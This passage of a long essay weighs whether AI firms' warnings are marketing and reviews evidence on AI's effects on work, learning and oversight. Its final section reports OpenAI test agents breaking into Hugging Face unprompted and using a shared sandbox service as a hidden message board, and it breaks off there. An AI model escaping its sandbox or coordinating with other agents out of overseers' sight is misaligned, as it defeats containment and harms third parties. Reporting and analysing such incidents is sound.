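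Merchant's argument works for fears about jobs. OpenAI had just published research suggesting that about 19 percent of jobs would see at least half their tasks exposed to language models. A manager can learn from this that the product might cut costs, but not from a warning that AI might one day kill everyone. Noble's history therefore doesn't show that fear of extinction sells software.

In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the whole debate between optimists and pessimists. They begin at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. Answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna think such numbers come from fantasy and appeal to powerful people who want to see themselves as heroes. Meanwhile, Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams in front of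 his daughters, and later Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, because facial recognition software wrongly matched them to pictures of criminals.

Bender told KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that both camps believe AI is imminent and inevitable, and so hold "the same position with just a different twist at the end." They do share those assumptions, and it is fair to question them, but the difference in their conclusions matters a good deal. If two forecasters agree that a hurricane is coming but disagree about whether it will hit a town, the residents will want to know which of them is right. The wrongful arrests are serious, but they are not evidence about whether superintelligence is possible.

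Other critics focus on how the warnings help companies. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) collects suggestions that the warnings make products look sophisticated, draw attention away from copyright and surveillance, and let executives dominate discussions of regulation with the message that "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you". Frightening stories are good for media companies too.

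James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, made the most sweeping version of the charge in 2025. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he calls the prophecy "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". In his view, it excuses enormous valuations for companies without a clear path to profit and makes their founders look like humanity's reluctant guardians. He also thinks it draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their bathroom breaks.

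AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, added a comparison with the tobacco industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls the 1953 meeting at which cigarette executives agreed on a tactic of sowing doubt. He thinks AI executives do something new by answering evidence of present harm with talk of much larger future harm. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated their warning about extinction. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules AI companies had designed, and within months, he writes, she was pushing to water down the EU's AI Act.

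Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on this at a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it. This makes his version more plausible than a conspiracy but harder to test, since an executive who believed the story would behave in much the same way. He also mentions that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. If frightening the public were good for business, it is surprising that an industry with a real catastrophic risk never tried it.

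### What a motive shows

A roofer has a financial reason to tell you that your roof leaks, so it makes sense not to take his word for it. But the roof may still leak, and you would want somebody to check.

Suppose, for example, that you think there is a 20 percent chance that a new AI system is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. If its maker would issue a warning whether or not the system was dangerous, the warning isn't evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 20 percent. If the maker would be four times as likely to warn when the danger was real, the odds become 4 to 4, or 50 percent. Your estimate should fall below 20 percent only if companies are more likely to warn about safe systems than about dangerous ones, and none of these critics has shown that. The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Neither Meta's promise of a loyal assistant nor its motive for making that promise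 should persuade anyone about whether assistants will be loyal.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report about how its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing because other carmakers are less cautious. He calls the AI industry's version "doom trolling". He argues that if companies believe their warnings, they must stop work immediately and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money.

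This leaves out a developer who thinks that leaving the work to others would raise the chance of disaster from 10 percent to 12 percent. Newport is right to be suspicious of this excuse, because if every developer uses it, nobody slows down. But a developer can sincerely believe it even though it is convenient. One of Newport's readers pointed out that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s also knew about a grave risk and carried on, so carrying on is poor evidence that a company sees no danger.

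### Checking the predictions

If either accusation is the whole story, it should have consequences that somebody could look for.

| Where to look | If the promise of help is only a pitch | If the warnings are only a pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Statements older than the companies | Few people made the promise before they had something to sell | Few people gave the warning before they had something to sell |
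| Private documents | Companies doubt that they can control their products | Companies treat the danger as a slogan |
| Securities filings | Companies admit dangers that their publicity leaves out | The danger disappears where false statements are illegal |
| Costs | Companies drop the promise when it becomes expensive | Nobody gives up money because of the danger |
| Timing | Reassurance follows bad news | Warnings come just before share sales |
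| Customers | People buy what they think is loyal | People buy because they are afraid |

Nobody invented the fear of advanced AI to sell chatbots, though a company can still use it for that purpose. I. J. Good published his argument about ultraintelligent machines in 1965, and O'Sullivan himself traces the idea from the 1950s through Eliezer Yudkowsky to Nick Bostrom. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, quotes OpenAI's announcement of December 2015, which said it was hard to imagine how much AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly". OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no products. The promise that computers would help people is just as old, and appears in J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 paper.

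*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) similarly rejects the accusation that Elon Musk used warnings as a business tactic, citing the $10 million he gave to keep AI beneficial. The gift counts in his favor because he made it before he helped to found OpenAI. The survey relies instead on the fact that he made it two years before anyone accused him, but the date of the accusation doesn't matter.

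**Private documents.** According to the AI Now Institute, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Critics can fairly contrast this with the humanitarian language the two companies use in public. Fortune (2025) reports that their deal also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI alone and capped the size of the models it could train. Companies don't usually bargain over the right to build something they consider a slogan, so the deal shows that they took AGI seriously as a source of money. It doesn't show whether they also took it seriously as a danger. Emails released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are better evidence on that question, because they show OpenAI's founders worrying among themselves, years before ChatGPT, that one company or person might control AGI.

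**Securities filings.** Anthropic filed for a public share sale in 2026. In the amended filing of November 10, it said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The policy treats such acceleration as a reason for more caution, so the company was still warning of danger in a document where false statements are illegal. But the same statement also implies to investors that the company's products are about to improve very quickly. Lawyers also like to list every risk they can think of, because disclosing a risk makes a company harder to sue over it. Filings are therefore a better check on companies that stay silent about a risk than on companies that warn of it.

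**Costs.** Hanna told KQED that many people who warn of doom work in the industry, and gave the example of *AI 2027*, a scenario that can end in human extinction. She said its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI, but he had resigned in 2024, the year before he published it. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he didn't know it would when he refused. His behavior is very hard to explain as marketing for OpenAI.

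The companies have given up much less. Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission", and Microsoft said it would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Microsoft was promising to give something up later, whereas Anthropic did give something up, though not much, when it decided in November 2026 to delay training its next model. In 2023, Merchant objected that if OpenAI were truly afraid of its product, it wouldn't attach it to a search engine for billions of people. Altman's answer was that early release lets OpenAI make mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low." That answer is consistent both with sincere concern and with the need to meet revenue projections of $1 billion.

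Müller and Spielkamp, two of Kayser-Bril's colleagues, argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions* that talk of extinction costs companies little, because their profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. But a warning can cost a company money long before either happens if it persuades legislators to pass laws or courts to hold the company liable.

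**Timing.** AI companies raise money so often that this test is nearly useless against the warnings. Suppose a company has two funding rounds a year, six months apart, and we count any warning within three months before or after a round as suspicious. Every warning would then count as suspicious, because the two six-month windows cover the whole year.

More strikingly, Zuckerberg published his second letter days after a Meta model hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. This timing fits the idea that reassurance follows bad news. However, Meta released the letter in eight languages, so it probably took longer than a few days to prepare.

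**Customers.** In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. More than a billion people worldwide use AI anyway, so fear evidently doesn't keep all customers away. But nothing in the polls suggests that it attracts them, and people who think a product is developing too fast seem likely to support laws against it.

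Paid advertising is more revealing, because a company chooses it to win customers. Anthropic warns about superintelligence as often as any large AI company. In February 2026 it bought a commercial during the Super Bowl, the most expensive airtime on American television. *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam Altman’s skin* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the commercial as a direct attack on OpenAI. It made fun of chatbots that slip advertisements into their advice and did not mention AI ending the world.

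Investors are a different audience, and someone deciding whether to put billions into a company that loses money may well be impressed by talk of a machine that could transform or destroy civilization. The AI Now Institute calls this AGI's "market-boosting function", and thinks warnings of doom have the same effect as promises of AGI. This is the most convincing form of the accusation that the warnings are marketing. But promises alone would impress investors, so it doesn't explain why some companies also warn of danger.

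### What each company has to sell

Nearly every forecast in this debate suits the business of the person who makes it.

| Company | Where the money comes from | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising | Free assistants for billions of people | Zuckerberg predicts "invention, not automation", while Meta sells automated advertising |
| Microsoft | Office software and computing services | AI that helps workers rather than replacing them | Suleyman says nobody knows how to guarantee control |
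| Nvidia | Chips | Fast growth, few restrictions, and open models that anyone can run on its chips | Little; it profits whether AI helps workers or replaces them |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Subscriptions and paid agents | Superintelligence is near, so investors should pay for it now | Warnings that their own products could cause a catastrophe |
| AMI Labs | Investors | LLMs won't reach human-level AI | LeCun said so before he founded the company |

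Meta has changed its position most. For years it gave away the parameters of its best models. This lost Meta few sales, because it earned its money from advertising, and it hurt companies that charged for access to their models. In his letter of July 2025, however, Zuckerberg said superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, Nolan (2025) took this as a hint that Meta might release less. By August 2026 Zuckerberg was arguing that restricting open models would be a mistake, and he promised that Meta would soon resume releasing "some" of its own. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* ran footage of him presenting an open model called Muse.

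AI became much more capable in the year between the two letters, so if danger had been Meta's main reason for caution, the company would probably have become more careful. Commercial motives explain the change better. In 2025 Meta was building an expensive new laboratory and had reason to keep the results to itself. A year later the best open models were Chinese, and Meta could hope to become the American alternative. Zuckerberg could reasonably reply that withholding a model protects nobody once a similar one is freely available. Still, in 2025 Meta cited the risks of superintelligence when it had a business reason to close its models, which is close to what LeCun accuses other companies of doing.

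LeCun's forecasts also suit his business. AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026, before it had a product, from investors betting that world models would succeed where LLMs fail. If LLMs turn out to be enough, much of that money will have been wasted. His claim that machines of his design will be controllable is also useful to a company that hopes to sell them. But he published the design in 2022 and called LLMs "doomed" in 2023, while he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on LLMs. His opinion was awkward for his employer then, and he founded a company that matched it only later.

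Something similar is probably true of many people in the table. Those who expect superintelligence soon tend to join companies that are trying to build it, and those who think the method is wrong leave to try another. We would therefore see a close match between opinions and interests even if everybody were honest. An opinion is more suspicious when it changes along with the interest, as Meta's did on open models.

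### How many subscriptions would pay for it

By Fortune's figures from October 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That is up to $740 billion in total. A subscription to an AI assistant often costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. To bring in as much as the four companies are spending, they would need

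$740 billion ÷ $240 ≈ 3.1 billion

subscriptions for a year, from nearly 40 percent of everyone alive. Equipment lasts more than a year, so it is fairer to spread the cost. Over five years it comes to $148 billion a year, or about 620 million subscriptions. That is a huge number, but not an absurd one for companies that already have billions of users.

However, those 620 million subscribers would cover only what the companies spent in 2026. If the companies spend the same amount every year, by the fifth year they will be paying off five years of equipment at once, and they will need 3.1 billion subscribers again. That doesn't include electricity, staff or any profit.

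Other products need far fewer customers. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical agent that costs $30,000 a year and does the work of an employee who costs $60,000.

| Product | Price per year | Sales needed to bring in $148 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant at $20 a month | $240 | 617 million |
| Professional assistant at $200 a month | $2,400 | 62 million |
| Agent that replaces an employee | $30,000 | 4.9 million |

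An AI company can earn as much from replacing one employee as from 125 ordinary subscribers. Companies therefore have a strong reason to sell replacement labor, whatever they say about amplifying human potential. Merchant was already writing in 2023 that the great promise of OpenAI's products was to save on labor costs.

But an AI company can also charge a lot for helping workers. If a programmer who earns $150,000 gets 30 percent more done with an AI agent, the extra work is worth about $45,000 a year, and her employer could pay $30,000 for the agent without laying anyone off. The arithmetic suggests that a $20 helper for everyone can't be the whole plan, but it doesn't show that the rest of the plan is to replace people.

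Zuckerberg argues that computing power will always be limited, so if people can use it to invent very valuable things, that will make more sense than using it to automate existing jobs. But whether it goes to invention depends on who pays more. Suppose an hour of computing can either do an accountant's work, which is worth $50 to her employer, or help a teenager design a toy, for which he can afford $5. The employer would win the auction that Meta plans. The toy might turn out to be worth millions, but the teenager has to pay before anyone knows that.

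There are several reasons to be cautious about the $740 billion total. Not all of it is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and all four companies would need data centers even without chatbots. Some of the companies rent computing power to other businesses, which have to find the paying customers themselves. Buildings last much longer than five years, and AI chips may become outdated in less than that.

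Advertising can also pay for much of the equipment. PPC Land reports that Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in one recent quarter, or about $237 billion a year. Meta's planned spending for 2026, spread over five years, is at most $29 billion a year. If AI increased Meta's advertising revenue by about 12 percent, that would cover the equipment without any subscriptions. Meta's Advantage+ tools already choose audiences and budgets for advertisers, work that people used to do, and by the second quarter of 2026 they were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year.

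Meta can therefore afford to give an assistant away, as Zuckerberg promises. The advertisers who pay for it would then have different interests from the people who use it. Zuckerberg says Meta will offer a fully private mode in which even the company can't see what people tell their agents. PPC Land points out that this promise covers only the agents, and that he never mentions advertising in 6,542 words about empowering people.

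## Whether AI adds to people's power: what studies measured, 2024 to 2026

Companies have reason to promise that AI empowers people whether or not it does, so it helps to look at what happens when people use it. The promise has at least three parts:

- AI helps the person who uses it.
- AI makes people as a whole better off.
- People keep the final say over what happens.

An AI product can make people more productive without protecting their jobs or their control over the work. An accountant may finish her work in half the time with AI, and her firm may then hire fewer accountants. If she has to approve more of the software's work than she can read, her approval is only a formality.

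### Chess with a computer

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match in Spain in which both players could consult a computer. He hoped human strategy and machine calculation together would produce better chess than either alone.

For some years, people working with computers could beat the best computers playing chess alone. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win an online tournament that June in which players could use any help they liked. They finished ahead of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, and in the final they beat a Russian grandmaster who also had computers and a strong partner. Some of their opponents had ratings about 1,000 points higher. Under the usual rating formula, a player that much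 weaker can expect about 3 points from 1,000 games. The amateurs' own chess therefore can't explain the result, but they were better at deciding what to ask their computers.

The advantage didn't last. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, among others, doubted that adding a person to a good program helped much. In a 2017 tournament a program playing alone came first, and the best human-machine team came third.

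Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move and may use any program, gives more recent evidence. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. As late as 2017, Edwards beat a Russian champion with a move that both people and programs had missed because at first glance it seemed to lose a piece. He thinks that programs based on neural networks have since ended most such opportunities.

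The next final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) reports that 126 of its 136 games were draws. The other ten counted as wins only because one of the players, a former champion, had died. Ten people shared the title. For the following final, the organizers could find only 15 qualified players willing to fill 17 places.

Some players still think they contribute something. In the LessWrong discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player said that people look for mistakes in opening books, steer opponents into them, and know the weaknesses of different programs. This may help against a careless opponent, but it didn't produce any wins in the final.

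Chess may understate how much people can add to AI. If perfect play leads to a draw, people cannot improve on a program that never loses, whereas medicine and law have no such limit. Still, correspondence players chose every move throughout this period, even as their choices gradually stopped affecting the result.

### Teams of people and AI

Researchers have compared people, AI and teams of both in many other tasks. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched more than 5,000 papers for experiments that measured all three. They found 106, from January 2020 to June 2023, with 370 results. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which gives the difference between two averages in standard deviations of individual scores.

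| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19, which could be chance |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

Both sides can cite this table. AI clearly helped the people who used it, but on average the stronger of the two, person or AI, would have done better alone than they did together.

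The last two rows matter most for the future. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an experiment in which people used an AI that was right 73 percent of the time, both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The difference seems to come from how well people knew when to overrule the AI. Suppose each question had two possible answers, people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, and people reconsidered only when they and the AI disagreed. Then people in the bird task settled about 86 percent of the disagreements correctly, compared with 61 percent if they had always trusted themselves. People in the hotel task settled about 60 percent correctly, compared with 69 percent if they had always trusted the AI.

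If this is typical, people add the most on tasks they already do better than the AI. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews. Showing people explanations of the AI's answers, or its confidence level, made no significant difference on average.

This result is not conclusive, for two reasons. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and those teams did slightly better than either the person or the AI alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, and a partnership may be most useful for those tasks.

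Later experiments have found similar problems. In a 2024 trial in *JAMA Network Open*, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored only slightly better than the others, with a median of 76 percent against 74 percent, even though GPT-4 working alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

People can also misjudge whether AI is helping them. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have since improved a great deal. By early 2026 METR thought programmers were probably gaining time, but it no longer trusted its measurements, partly because many programmers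 didn't want to work without AI even for a study.

### Learning with an AI tutor

Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to help people understand problems, so by his standard it matters what people can later do without the computer. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in 2024 with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students who never had it, but scored 17 percent lower than them on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm.

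Three randomized trials in 2026 also had mixed results. In Sierra Leone, teachers led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, or more than a year of typical progress. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The stronger students gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and their classmates.

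In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the Khan Academy website with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and their gains were small, about as large as the site produces without it. Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same courses, taught by 30 instructors at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

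Google was testing its own product, so its result needs independent confirmation. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that teachers in Sierra Leone decided when and how the class used the tutor, whereas a student working alone can ask for the answer. This is a guess, because the trials also differed in country, age and what they measured. Still, an assistant that does exactly what its user asks can leave that user less capable, which is a problem for anyone who equates an AI's obedience with its user's empowerment.

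### Jobs and wages

It is harder to test whether AI helps workers in general, because researchers cannot assign half the economy to go without it. The clearest warning sign concerns young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, although the title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement". A year earlier, they had used records from the payroll company ADP to estimate a relative decline of 13 percent. That earlier decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks, and they did not see it where AI mostly augments workers.

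The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, but it did not find a fall in total employment. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so other causes, such as a weak economy, probably explain part of the decline.

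These findings can be reconciled. Suppose that people in an occupation work from age 22 to 61, with equal numbers at each age, and that employers start hiring 20 percent fewer 22-year-olds each year than before but dismiss nobody. After four years, there are 20 percent fewer workers aged 22 to 25, but the whole occupation has shrunk by only 2 percent, which is hard to detect in figures for total employment.

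Interviews with employers support this explanation. Three Anthropic economists interviewed people at 58 American businesses for the company's *Working with AI* (2026). According to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), only two of the businesses had eliminated a job and dismissed the person doing it because of automation. Ten had hired people because of AI. But two thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without it, and nine had cut back on contractors. One financial company had dropped well over a hundred data processors and developers abroad. All the businesses were Anthropic's customers, and the economists did not choose them at random, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

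Some employees kept the benefits for themselves. One manager complained that his staff used the ten hours a week they saved with AI to walk their dogs.

Anthropic has also published a model of what might happen by 2030, written by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three other economists, who stress that its three scenarios are not forecasts. In the model, when AI takes over a task completely, the owners of capital receive everything that employers used to pay for it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) reports the results. In the "modest" scenario, the economy ends up 1.6 percent larger than it would be without AI, and unemployment barely changes. The table shows the other two scenarios, with the last two rows derived from the first two.

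| | Without AI | "Substantial" | "Extreme" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 100 | 108.3 | 132.4 |
| Share that goes to workers | 60% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total pay | 60 | 60.8 | 59.8 |
| Total income of owners | 40 | 47.5 | 72.6 |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is almost a third larger, but workers together earn slightly less than they would have without AI. Pay for office and professional work falls by 11.5 percent, other pay rises by 33.6 percent, and unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. Owners' income grows by about 80 percent. Many workers own shares through their pensions, and governments can tax owners, so people in general could still be better off. That would depend on who owns what and how governments respond, and better AI wouldn't determine either.

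### What people hand over

Anthropic publishes the most detailed records of how much people let AI do by itself. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user works with Claude to learn something, check work or improve a draft. In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation made up 56 percent of conversations on its website in January 2025. The share fell to 47 percent that August, when automation briefly overtook it, and rose to 52 percent in November. By February 2026 it was 53 percent, according to PPC Land.

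These figures cover only conversations on the website, so they support the empowerment view less than they appear to. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software mostly use it to automate tasks, although Anthropic (2026) noted in its March edition that automation had fallen sharply there too. Programming was also moving from the website to agents. If the users who delegate most leave for another product, the remaining users will look more collaborative even if nobody's habits have changed.

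In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that a typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth on its website but a single instruction in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. About two thirds of the difference in Claude's autonomy between the two products came from people delegating more of the same tasks.

People can hand over tasks without losing power, as chief executives do. In a survey of about 9,700 users, those who automated most were also the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Of all respondents, 86 percent said AI made them faster and 57 percent said it made their skills more valuable. Only 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their own jobs within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of job loss above 60 percent. The respondents were regular users of Claude, and 30 percent worked in computing and mathematical jobs. Their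 reports of working faster may be unreliable, since the programmers METR studied badly misjudged their own productivity.

### Who checks the work

AI companies use their own agents more than almost anyone else, so their experience may show what is coming. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished on their own 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

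If a project consisted of three of these two-to-four-hour tasks in a row, and success at each was independent of the others, agents would have finished about 1 project in 100 unaided in March and about 1 in 10 in October. Most projects would therefore still have needed a person. The Rundown AI reported earlier OpenAI figures for tasks of four to eight hours, which showed that more than half of the successful tasks had needed a person to step in.

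By September, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days' worth of research for every day its people worked, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). At the same time, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a slowdown. At Anthropic, the share of AI research that Claude led from start to finish under supervision rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*.

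Agents described as working "under supervision" may not be supervised closely. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to watch the agents for them. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up and supervising AI grew from 10 percent of AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent the following spring.

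Companies function even though managers don't read everything their staff write, but a manager usually knows what her staff are good at and can expect most of them to tell her about a serious problem. The hotel review results suggest that people are poor at choosing what to check when the machine is better at the task than they are.

The agents also spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for someone to reply. For now this shows that people are in charge, but it also gives a company that wants faster results a reason to let its agents wait less.

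OpenAI wrote in its September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), that AGI "must be democratically governed". An employee who approves an agent's experiment keeps the final say with OpenAI, but that does not by itself give the public control.

### Why people might stay in control

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best general argument that people will keep control. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. New methods can arrive quickly, but adoption moves only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories took nearly 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines built around steam engines.

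They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a program for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

This slowness gives people time to keep control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it, much as people went from lifting things to operating cranes. They argue that companies will have a commercial reason to maintain control, since uncontrolled AI would make too many costly mistakes, and they want regulation to strengthen that incentive. They also argue that a machine's power depends on what people allow it to do and doesn't follow automatically from its intelligence, so people can limit that power without first solving the problem of giving the machine good objectives.

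Some of the 2026 evidence fits this well. The growth of "meta-work" at Anthropic is almost exactly what they predicted. Many of the businesses in the company's interviews found that automation ordered by management stalled because it needed help from experts who did not want to build their own replacements, and one employee compared this to digging his own grave.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), some of the people behind the scenario *AI 2027* replied that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to redesign anything. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to use electric motors properly, but an employee can open a chatbot in a browser. Slow adoption in hospitals also provides little protection if the danger comes from inside an AI company, where adoption is fast. In six months, the share of Anthropic's research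 led by Claude rose from almost none to a quarter.

The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and several of their opponents published a list of points they agreed on. The list included that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a very strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They still disagreed about whether that was likely. Much of the argument for human control therefore depends on a forecast, as LeCun's does.

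### How helpful AI could leave people powerless

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that organizations will keep wanting people in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, considers what would happen if organizations no longer needed people. They argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers who obey it, and a company needs workers, so people can put pressure on them by striking, refusing to fire on a crowd, or taking their money elsewhere.

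If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, each organization has a reason to use it, and those that refuse may lose to rivals that don't. People then have less and less to withhold. These losses can reinforce each other. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has more reason to listen to them than to its unemployed citizens, and the companies can use their profits to influence the laws. People could end up with little influence over how they live even if no AI disobeys anyone and every assistant is as loyal as Zuckerberg promises.

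Vitalik Buterin made part of this argument in 2023. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could find it hard to take their power back, because by the time most of them noticed they were losing it, they might no longer have the means to object.

Countries that rely on oil revenue are a rough test of the argument, because their governments depend less on taxing citizens. Many are dictatorships, which fits. Norway isn't, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Institutions can evidently outlast the need that helped create them, though Norway's government still needs its citizens for nearly everything except revenue.

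Several AI safety researchers have objected that loyal, superhuman AI advisers would warn people who were about to lose their influence, and voters could then insist on laws to prevent it. This is a good objection to the idea that people would drift into powerlessness without noticing, but it works less well against the problem of competition. A shopkeeper's adviser could tell him that everyone would be better off if no shop replaced its staff, and also that his own shop will close if he alone keeps his staff.

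Others point out that people would still own property and vote. Retired people are perhaps the best evidence that this gives people power, since they do little paid work, yet politicians are afraid of them. But they paid taxes for decades, many own houses and shares, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too. A 22-year-old who never finds a job has few of these advantages.

No measurement settles the dispute between *Gradual Disempowerment* and its critics. One of the few relevant numbers that economists already track is the share of income that goes to workers. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, that share is still 45 percent in 2030, so employers would need a great many people. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up for the losses in that scenario would take payments worth about 9 percent of the economy, and they warn that transfers on that scale "have no precedent".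 That seems a little too pessimistic, because by their own comparison the United States already spends about as much on Social Security and Medicare, although those programs go mainly to retired people. The reasoning in *Gradual Disempowerment* implies that anyone who wants similar payments for people displaced by AI should ask for them while employers still need workers, because a strike would still hurt employers then.

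## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the argument that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. Until then, people arguing about whether AI would stay under control had relied mostly on theory and artificial tests. The break-in gave them a real case, and they disagreed about what it meant.

### What the agents did

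The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Most of the trouble came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

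Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. An agent stuck on one of them left a request for help in a shared service that the sandboxes used for installing software. Other agents found it and began using the service as a message board.

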